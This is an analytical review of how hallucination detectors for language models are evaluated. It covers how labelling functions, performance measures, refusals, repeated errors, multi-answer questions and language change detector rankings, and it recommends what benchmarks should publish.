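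Some detectors do better under the judge's labels, so the paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply across all methods is too broad. On Llama, length-normalized entropy improves by 0.07, and perplexity on TriviaQA improves from 0.733 to 0.789. These gains are consistent with ROUGE errors that are mostly unrelated to the detectors' scores.

### How large the reported fall is

The abstract of *The Illusion of Progress* reports drops of up to 45.9%. That figure is for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where AUROC falls from 0.852 to 0.584. The drop of 0.268 is 31% of the starting value, and 45.9% of the final value. It is also 76% of perplexity's advantage over chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. The version published at EMNLP in November 2025 still gives 45.9%.

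The 0.852 is itself somewhat doubtful. On Mistral, perplexity tends to fall as answers get longer (a correlation of −0.42), and ROUGE tends to mark long answers wrong. Perplexity should therefore do worse than chance under ROUGE, with an AUROC below 0.5. But no AUROC in the paper's full tables is below 0.5, even for detectors that hardly work. Janiak and colleagues may have scored each detector in whichever direction gave the higher AUROC. If so, the reported fall is for a detector that treats high perplexity as a sign that an answer is correct, which nobody would choose without seeing the labels first.

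Effective rank raises the same suspicion. The paper's appendix expects a low value to signal hallucination. But effective rank rises with answer length, and it scores 0.925 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers under labels that penalize length, which is consistent with a high value being treated as the signal instead. The conclusion about length would still hold, since the direction is obvious for length and semantic entropy, but the perplexity figures for Mistral need checking.

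The human evaluation is also weaker than it looks. Three people judged 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. Against their verdicts, the LLM judge had a precision of 0.736 in finding false answers and ROUGE had 0.401, with a recall of 0.957 for both. The chance-corrected agreement was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE. These figures are consistent with 70 false answers and 130 correct ones, divided as follows:

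| Labelling function | False answers flagged | False answers missed | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 67 | 3 | 24 |
| ROUGE | 67 | 3 | 100 |

The team did not draw these 200 cases at random from all the answers. The main text describes a random selection that balances cases where ROUGE and the judge conflict, while an appendix says that the team deliberately chose conflicts. At least 76 of the 200 must have been conflicts, but they can't all have been, because then exactly one of the two would have flagged each false answer and their recalls would add up to 1, which they don't. A set with extra conflicts exaggerates how often the weaker function errs on ordinary answers, so the agreement of 0.142 doesn't show how well ROUGE usually performs.

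The earlier version of the paper said that ROUGE had high precision but missed many hallucinations, which is the opposite of what the figures show. The published conference version corrects this to high recall and low precision, but its next paragraph still says that ROUGE has high precision.

Even the judge, the better function, was too strict in this sample. It marked 24 of the 130 correct answers wrong, so 26% of the answers it labelled "wrong" were correct. If those errors were unrelated to the detectors' scores, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as about 0.71. The error rate is probably lower on a random sample, but a low AUROC measured with a judge may still be partly due to the judge's errors.

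### Why two studies disagree about length

Janiak and colleagues conclude that answer length can rival complex detectors even with labels from an LLM judge. In the experiments of Santilli and colleagues, length came last under such labels. The main evidence for length as a rival comes from the few-shot prompt, where the average AUROCs under the judge were:

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
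| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length among ten samples | 0.751 | 0.610 |

The best result for length on Llama comes from the variation in length among ten samples, which is a crude form of sampling agreement. The variation is zero if the model answers "Paris" ten times and large if it sometimes writes a paragraph of guesses. The other study's baseline was the length of one answer. By that measure, length also ranks last on Llama in this study, 0.09 behind length-normalized entropy. The two studies therefore disagree only on Mistral, where the length of one answer beats perplexity and length-normalized entropy.

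The two papers also report different things. A detector can rank last by only a small margin. Santilli and colleagues averaged over four models, which could hide one model on which length works. Janiak and colleagues also compared length with weaker detectors, such as effective rank, so there were more detectors that length could outperform.

Refusals could account for some of length's success on Llama, because Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations. With the few-shot prompt, Llama refused to answer 19% of questions from NQ-Open and 22% from SQuAD, but only 2% from TriviaQA. A refusal usually takes a sentence, while the examples in the prompt lead the model to answer in a word or two, so length can pick out refusals without detecting any false statements. Consistent with this, the length of Llama's answer scores 0.69 on NQ-Open and SQuAD and 0.64 on TriviaQA. This explanation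 doesn't fit Mistral, which seldom refused and for which length did best on TriviaQA, at 0.729.

The reference results of Ielanskyi and colleagues fall between the two positions. With labels averaged over several judges, answer length was among the top three detectors in 31% of the tests, more often than perplexity but far less often than length-normalized semantic entropy, at 56%. So length seems to carry some real information about errors on some models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model adds context and elaboration to keep a false answer coherent, and that early mistakes lead to more mistakes.

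A detector that correlates with length may still be picking up real errors. Semantic entropy has a correlation of 0.63 with length on Mistral, and if long answers there really are wrong more often, penalizing them is partly justified. It is unjustified only if the link between length and error is an artifact of the labelling function. Comparing detectors on answers of similar length would help separate the two cases, because length would then have little effect on either the detector's scores or the labels.

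### The case for ROUGE on short answers

In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) defend ROUGE-L for short answers. They argue that it works like marking a short-answer exam by keywords. If the reference is "Gagarin" and the model writes "Yuri Gagarin", the score is 0.67, above their cut-off of 0.5, so the answer counts as correct. They say vector similarity can go wrong when an answer has a few extra words. Some questions also have several correct answers with different meanings, which causes problems for a method that compares meanings. Checking whether the answer and the reference entail each other would need another model. For long texts and conversations, they recommend more robust methods than ROUGE.

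Their evidence is a set of worked cases, with no count of how often people agreed with the labels. In one case, the question is who the temple of Vesta was built for, and some sampled answers are "the goddess Vesta". This scores exactly 0.5 against the reference "Vesta" and passes, but "the Roman goddess Vesta" would score 0.4 and fail. The defence holds only when answers are within a word or two of the reference.

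In the few-shot tests in *The Illusion of Progress*, where prompts included worked examples, ROUGE labelled 63.7% of Llama's TriviaQA answers correct and the judge labelled 69.4% correct. Perplexity ranked first among the detectors under both labelling functions, scoring 0.783 and 0.784. On Mistral, the ranking still changed with the labels despite the same examples. Effective rank led semantic entropy by 0.08 under ROUGE but trailed it by 0.035 under the judge.

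ROUGE also performed better than its reputation suggests when Janiak and colleagues compared it with other automatic measures. On Llama's zero-shot answers, it predicted the judge's labels with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.830 for UniEval, a fact-checking measure, and 0.769 for BERTScore. This suggests that ROUGE often scores correct answers above wrong ones and that much of the damage comes from the fixed cut-off. Santilli and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about cut-offs from their human verdicts.

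Wang and colleagues use ROUGE labels to compare their own detector, effective rank, with semantic entropy on three models and four datasets. Effective rank scores higher on average for each model, but only by 0.005, 0.005 and 0.002. A small bias in the labels would be enough to change this result, and such gaps would be hard to trust even with perfect labels.

The version of effective rank in the table above differs from Wang and colleagues' version, so its large fall does not directly refute their detector. Wang and colleagues take one hidden state from each of ten samples, so the number of states does not depend on answer length. Janiak and colleagues seem to use the states of the tokens in a single answer. A longer answer has more states, which can occupy more directions, and this would explain the correlation of about 0.8 between effective rank and length. Eigenscore is a closer comparison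 because it also uses several samples and stays within 0.006 of effective rank in Wang and colleagues' averages. It lost 0.08 on Llama and 0.16 on Mistral when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE. Rescoring Wang and colleagues' stored answers with a judge would show whether effective rank keeps its small lead.

### When a language model makes the labels

An LLM judge removes most of the length bias but may share other biases with the detectors. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model is part of a detector and also supplies the labels, the detector's errors will probably correlate with the labels' errors and inflate its score. Writing style could have a similar effect, because a confident tone may make the judge more likely to accept an answer and also raise the model's verbalized confidence. These biases are harder to find than length bias because length is easy to measure.

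Wrong labels are most likely to misrank detectors that are themselves LLM judges. Suppose a judge used as a detector and the model supplying the labels are each right about 75% of answers, roughly what one judge achieved on TRIVIA+, the set of answers based on supplied documents. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on $0.75^2+0.25^2$, or 62.5%, of the answers, so the detector looks less accurate than it is. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every answer, and the detector looks perfect.

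Chen and colleagues compared human and LLM-made labels on TRIVIA+. With human labels, an LLM judge given a few worked examples had an F1 of 0.69 and SelfCheckGPT 0.68. With LLM-made labels, the judge's F1 rose to 0.93 and SelfCheckGPT's only to 0.76. If the labelling model's errors were independent of the judge's, they would normally have lowered the judge's score, so the rise of 0.24 is strong evidence that the two share mistakes. F1 also depends on how many answers are labelled as hallucinations, which may explain part of SelfCheckGPT's smaller rise. SelfCheckGPT may also share a few of the labelling model's mistakes, because it uses a language model to compare texts.

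Similar errors also matter when detectors are trained on the labels. Using the noisy label sets in TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues found that errors that depend on the answer hinder detection significantly, unlike random ones. Labels from an LLM are likely to have answer-dependent errors, since a model tends to misread the same sorts of passage each time. A team that trains and tests a detector on LLM labels could think it detects hallucinations well when it has only learned to imitate the labelling model.

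## How the performance measure and the choice of questions change the ranking

Even with perfect labels, two detectors can swap places when the experimenters choose another performance measure or another set of questions.

### One set of scores, two winners

Suppose a model gives ten answers, six of them correct (C) and four wrong (W). Two detectors order the answers differently:

| Detector | Order, most trusted first | AUROC | Errors in the top 20% |
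|---|---|---|---|
| A | W C C C C C C W W W | 0.75 | 1 of 2 |
| B | C C W W C C C C W W | 0.67 | 0 of 2 |

Of the 24 pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, detector A ranks 18 correctly and detector B ranks 16. But A ranks a wrong answer as the safest, so a hospital that releases only the safest fifth of its model's answers should use B. If the hospital withholds only the three most doubtful answers, it should use A, which catches three of the four errors, while B catches two.

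B scores higher on measures that discard answers step by step, because an error at the top of the ranking lowers the accuracy at every step. The average accuracy over the top one, the top two and so on up to all ten answers (the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, or AUARC) is 0.64 for A and 0.72 for B. The prediction rejection ratio, the main measure in LM-Polygraph, rescales the same kind of area and is 0.15 for A and 0.41 for B. A benchmark that uses this ratio could therefore rank A and B differently from one that uses AUROC, even with identical scores and labels.

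### Ranking against calibration

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, ran sixteen detectors on answers written without reasoning and computed seven measures for each. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, verbalized confidence and P(True) rank Qwen3-4B's programs about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.658 and 0.636, each with a reported uncertainty of about 0.05. But their calibration errors are 0.183 and 0.404, so verbalized confidence is much better for a user who treats the scores as probabilities of being correct.

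On TriviaQA with the same model, the two kinds of measure give nearly opposite orders:

| Detector | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.858 | 0.535 |
| Sequence probability | 0.847 | 0.217 |
| Degree-matrix score | 0.757 | 0.378 |
| Eccentricity | 0.338 | 0.222 |

P(True) has the best AUROC of the sixteen detectors but the third-worst calibration error, while Eccentricity has the third-best calibration error despite having the worst AUROC, 0.338. That AUROC is well below chance, and Eccentricity also does worse than chance on TriviaQA with all the other models. The program may therefore have reversed the score, which the calibration error does not reveal.

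The team's main result, that the degree-matrix score and a related eigenvalue score do best overall, comes from averaging all seven measures. This average counts nearly the same result twice, because AUARC and the area under the risk-coverage curve add up to almost exactly 100 throughout the tables, even though the first is classed as a ranking measure and the second as a coverage measure. The tables also give the same Brier score, 17.18 ± 0.32, for two detectors on two different models, which looks like a copying error.

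### Why an AUROC does not carry over to another model

AUROC does not depend directly on the share of wrong answers, but it does depend on which answers are wrong. Take 100 easy questions, which two models both answer correctly, and 100 hard ones. On either model, a wrong answer gets a higher hallucination score than a correct answer to a hard question in 60% of pairs, and a higher score than an answer to an easy question in 95%. The weaker model gets 20 hard questions right and the stronger one 80. The AUROCs are then

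$$\frac{100\times0.95+20\times0.6}{120}=0.89\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{100\times0.95+80\times0.6}{180}=0.79.$$

The detector looks worse on the stronger model because that model has more correct answers that are hard to tell from its errors. On hard questions, the detector separates correct from wrong answers equally well for both models.

Some other measures, such as AUARC, depend more directly on how often the model answers correctly. On TriviaQA, Ou and colleagues found better average results for DeepSeek-V3, which they used as a black box through its interface, than for the small Qwen and Llama models. They suggest that black-box models may be better than white-box ones at telling correct answers from wrong ones in question answering and maths. With the degree-matrix score, DeepSeek-V3 has a higher AUARC than Qwen3-4B (0.79 against 0.50) but a lower AUROC (0.57 against 0.76). DeepSeek-V3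 answers about three quarters of the questions correctly, so its AUARC would be high even with random scores.

AUPR has a similar problem. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that replacing ROUGE labels with labels from an LLM judge changed AUPR even more than AUROC. Part of that change occurs because a detector with random scores has an expected AUPR equal to the share of answers labeled wrong. ROUGE marked 71% of Mistral's TriviaQA answers wrong and the judge marked 35% wrong, so the random detector's AUPR would fall from 0.71 to 0.35.

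Even two rows of one table may be based on different answers. On GSM8K maths problems with Qwen3-1.7B, fourteen of the sixteen detectors have an AUPR between 0.02 and 0.035 for finding correct answers. Verbalized confidence has 0.18 and P(True) has 0.14, although their AUROCs are only 0.55 and 0.37. Detectors that rank answers this poorly could not raise AUPR that much, so the answers in these two rows must have been correct far more often, perhaps because the prompts produced new answers. The table therefore doesn't show whether P(True) would beat sampling on the same answers.

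### Testing whether confidences are coherent

Calibration also depends on the questions, since a model that is well calibrated on a whole benchmark can still be overconfident on the benchmark's medical questions. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) therefore propose also testing whether a model's confidences could all belong to one consistent set of probabilities.

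One check adds up the confidences in competing answers to a question, which should total 1. Another uses two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Supplying the director's name can't make the question harder, so confidence should not drop. A third compares the confidences for two wordings of the same question.

The team applied these checks to verbalized confidence, P(True) and the share of 16 samples that agree, mainly on a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. On 1,500 factual questions from SimpleQA, agreement had an AUROC of 0.825, against 0.559 for verbalized confidence and 0.596 for P(True). Agreement was also the best calibrated of the three. The totals for verbalized confidence differed from 1 by 5.1 on average, about as much as if the model had given six competing answers and been certain of each. The agreement scores always total 1 because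 they are shares of the same set of samples.

On the two-step questions, however, agreement violated the rule by dropping after the hint 31% of the time, while the methods that ask the model violated it as little as 4.9% of the time. Matta and colleagues rightly give those methods little credit for this, since a detector that assigns a confidence of 1 to everything never violates the rule.

They attribute the 31% to incoherence in the model, but some of it could be sampling noise. If a model gives its main answer 80% of the time both with and without the hint, two sets of 16 samples will show a drop in about 40% of cases by chance. Repeating the test with more samples would distinguish incoherence from noise. Until then, the coherence checks are more useful for detecting confidences stuck near 1 than for ranking detectors.

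### Different tasks, different winners

The type of question can change the order even when the model, the labelling function and the samples stay the same. Li and colleagues report these AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Detector | Question answering | School maths | Theorem-based science | Code | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.783 | 0.645 | 0.638 | 0.832 |
| SelfCheckGPT, inference variant | 0.737 | 0.810 | 0.526 | 0.554 | 0.665 |
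| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore variant | 0.729 | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.674 | 0.788 |
| Sequence entropy ("LN-Entropy") | 0.661 | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.710 | 0.674 |

On each of the five tasks, one of these four detectors ranks first among the nine in the benchmark that do not read hidden states. The inference variant is the best of the nine on school maths but barely better than chance on theorem-based science, although it compares the same kind of samples in the same way on both. An average over all tasks would hide this difference, and adding a few more maths sets to the benchmark would change the average.

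The reasons for such shifts are often unclear, but four features of a question set have more predictable effects: refusals, errors that the model repeats, questions with several right answers, and the language of the questions.

### Refusals

The reply "I don't know" is neither a correct answer nor a false statement. Li and colleagues drop these replies, while *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations in both the judge's labels and the human evaluation.

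Whether refusals count as hallucinations can decide how well sampling agreement does. Suppose a model gives 60 correct answers, 20 false ones and 20 refusals, and semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.80 for separating the false answers from the correct ones. If the model refuses in every sample, the samples all mean the same thing and entropy is close to zero. Suppose a refusal therefore has higher entropy than a correct answer in only 20% of pairs. The AUROC is then 0.80 if the experimenters drop refusals and 0.50 if they count them as hallucinations. If the model instead refused in some samples and guessed in others, entropy would be high, and counting refusals as hallucinations would raise the AUROC.

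*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) also puts refusals and false answers under one label. Its appendix justifies this by reporting that only a small proportion of replies contained phrases such as "don't know" and "unable". That check needs repeating for every model, because refusal rates vary widely. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of models that recommend non-existent software packages, found rates from 1.27% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.51% for GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting. It also counted replies without usable code as refusals. The treatment of refusals would hardly matter for Claude Haiku 4.5, but for GPT-5.4-mini at that setting it could easily outweigh the differences between detectors.

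### Errors the model repeats

Sampling agreement cannot detect consistent errors, so its performance depends on how many of the wrong answers are consistent. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as consistent if a model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all meant the same thing. They built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, one in which all the wrong answers were consistent errors and one in which none were.

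The table shows the AUROC averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, SciQ and TriviaQA:

| Detector | Other errors | Consistent errors | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 | 0.42 |
| Token probability | 0.754 | 0.563 | 0.19 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.886 | 0.749 | 0.14 |
| P(True) | 0.788 | 0.664 | 0.12 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.909 | 0.807 | 0.10 |
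| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.937 | 0.864 | 0.07 |

Semantic entropy goes from the best detector that needs no training to the worst. It falls below chance because the model varies some of its correct answers but none of these wrong ones. Both of its figures are somewhat artificial because the team sorted the errors by the property that semantic entropy measures. The drops for the other detectors are more informative. Even the hidden states contain less signal when the model repeats its mistake. The experiment did not include verbalized confidence.

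An ordinary benchmark contains both kinds of error. Let $q$ be the share of wrong answers that are consistent errors. If the correct answers are the same in both comparisons, counting pairs gives

$$\text{AUROC}=(1-q)\,A_{\text{other}}+q\,A_{\text{consistent}}.$$

On the averages in the table, semantic entropy beats P(True) when $q$ is below about 32% and loses to it when $q$ is higher. Above 56%, semantic entropy also loses to token probability. The point where semantic entropy and P(True) cross varies from 15% to 43% in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set. In the eighth, semantic entropy stays ahead at every value of $q$. So two benchmarks with accurate labels can produce opposite rankings of these detectors just because one has more consistent errors.

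Consistent errors probably make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger models made about as many consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer errors of other kinds. If that trend continues in newer models, sampling agreement will perform worse relative to detectors that use other signals.

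$q$ also depends on how a consistent error is defined. Samples agree more often at a low temperature, so fewer errors would count as consistent at temperature 1 than at 0.5. Wrong labels can also inflate $q$, because a correct answer that the model always repeats is counted as a consistent error if the judge rejects it. These labelling mistakes would pull every detector's AUROC on consistent errors towards 0.5, so the true falls in AUROC may be smaller than reported.

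Different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. This is why the probe improves when it also uses the hidden states of a second model reading the answer.

### Questions with several right answers

Samples can disagree without any of them being wrong. If a user asks for an over-the-counter headache drug, a model may answer "acetaminophen" in 6 samples and "ibuprofen" in 12. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, built the MACE benchmark to measure how much this matters. Its 12,000 questions cover six subjects, including awards, political offices and rivers, and are divided equally among those with one, two, four and six correct answers. Many questions differ only in a detail,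 such as the range of years in which a person received an award, which keeps their difficulty similar.

For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, accuracy and average confidence in per cent were:

| | One right answer | Six right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 61.7 |
| Sampling agreement | 51.3 | 35.9 |
| Semantic entropy, as a confidence | 60.8 | 45.2 |
| Perplexity, as a confidence | 77.6 | 71.0 |
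| P(True) | 79.2 | 75.4 |
| Verbalized confidence | 94.8 | 92.3 |

When a question has more right answers, the model is right more often, but sampling agreement falls by 15 points, compared with only about 6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version. The team suggests that the larger model alternates between more right answers because it knows more of them.

Sampling agreement can misrank answers when a benchmark mixes questions that have different numbers of right answers. A correct answer to a question with six right answers may have an agreement of 0.3, while a wrong answer to a question with one right answer may have 0.5, so the wrong answer ranks higher. If every question had six right answers, and this lowered confidence equally for all of them, the ranking would not suffer. On mixed sets, most detectors' AUROC fell as the number of right answers varied more. Methods that ask the model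 about a finished answer, such as P(True), were steadier but weaker overall. A benchmark with only single-answer questions, as most trivia sets nearly are, therefore shows sampling agreement at its best.

The proposed remedy adds up the sequence probabilities of the sampled answers, so that an even split between two right answers gives a confidence near 1. According to the paper, this calibrates better than existing methods on mixed questions. But an even split between two wrong answers would give the same high confidence, so the method depends on models rarely splitting their samples between a few wrong answers.

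Ambiguous questions cause a related problem. "Who won the World Cup in 2019?" has at least three correct answers: the United States in women's football, England in men's cricket and South Africa in men's rugby. If a model divides its samples equally among them, semantic entropy is $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats, even though every sample is correct. If the benchmark's reference answers include all three, flagging any of them lowers semantic entropy's score. If they include only England, the other two answers are marked wrong, and flagging them raises the score. MACE cannot be used to measure how often this happens, because its questions come with complete lists of answers.

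### Other languages

Most of the comparisons use English, and models make many more errors in languages with less training text. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors also get worse in these languages. They asked questions about capitals, countries and official languages in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and exam questions in every language except Urdu. They tested three detectors on answers from four Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: a probe on the model's internal states, a version of SelfCheckGPT based on word frequencies, and semantic entropy.

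Accuracy dropped sharply in the low-resource languages, but the detectors' AUROC often dropped several times less and was sometimes higher than in English. The probe did better than both sampling methods, but it transferred poorly when trained only on English answers and needed training examples in the target language.

A detector can have the same AUROC in every language and still be more useful in some than in others. Suppose it flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones in each. If the model is right 80% of the time in English and 30% of the time in Bengali, 9% of the unflagged English answers are wrong, compared with 47% of the unflagged Bengali answers. The AUROCs also describe different sets of errors, so comparing them across languages has the same problem as comparing them across models.

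The measurements are also noisier outside English. The team judged about 90% of a sample of its translations correct. The labelling function, which looks for the reference answer within the model's reply, was right in over 95% of checked cases in English and over 88% in the other languages. The paper also describes the SelfCheckGPT score as higher for more consistent answers, but the printed formula, $1-\exp(-\text{average negative log-likelihood})$, gives them a lower score. If the code contains the same error, the comparison would understate how well that method works.

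The probe's advantage may not hold elsewhere. On Belebele, a multilingual set of multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues found that the best hidden-state method scored 0.751 on Llama-3.2-3B, against 0.803 for SAR, which uses samples and their probabilities. On Qwen3-14B, the best hidden-state method scored 0.752 and SAR scored 0.555. Verbalized confidence was close to chance on three of the four models.

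### What a benchmark needs to publish

Most of these problems would be visible if benchmarks published their results answer by answer. For each question, they should give the model's answer, its correctness label, whether it was a refusal, and every detector's score. For 1,000 answers and sixteen detectors, that is only 16,000 scores. Readers could then compute the measure that suits their use, include or exclude refusals, and check that all the detectors were run on the same answers. They could also resample the questions to see how often the top-ranked detector changes.

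Publishing the samples is as important as publishing the scores. Readers who have the samples' text, probabilities and temperature can count the consistent errors (wrong answers the model repeats across samples) and recompute AUROC with those errors excluded. The question file should state the language, list all acceptable answers, and mark questions that have more than one.

Teams that can't release model outputs can still report, for each model and question set, how many answers were correct, wrong and refused, and what share of the wrong answers the model repeated in every sample. Without at least those figures, a reader who sees semantic entropy beat P(True) by 0.05 can't tell whether it would also do better on a question set where the model repeats more of its wrong answers.
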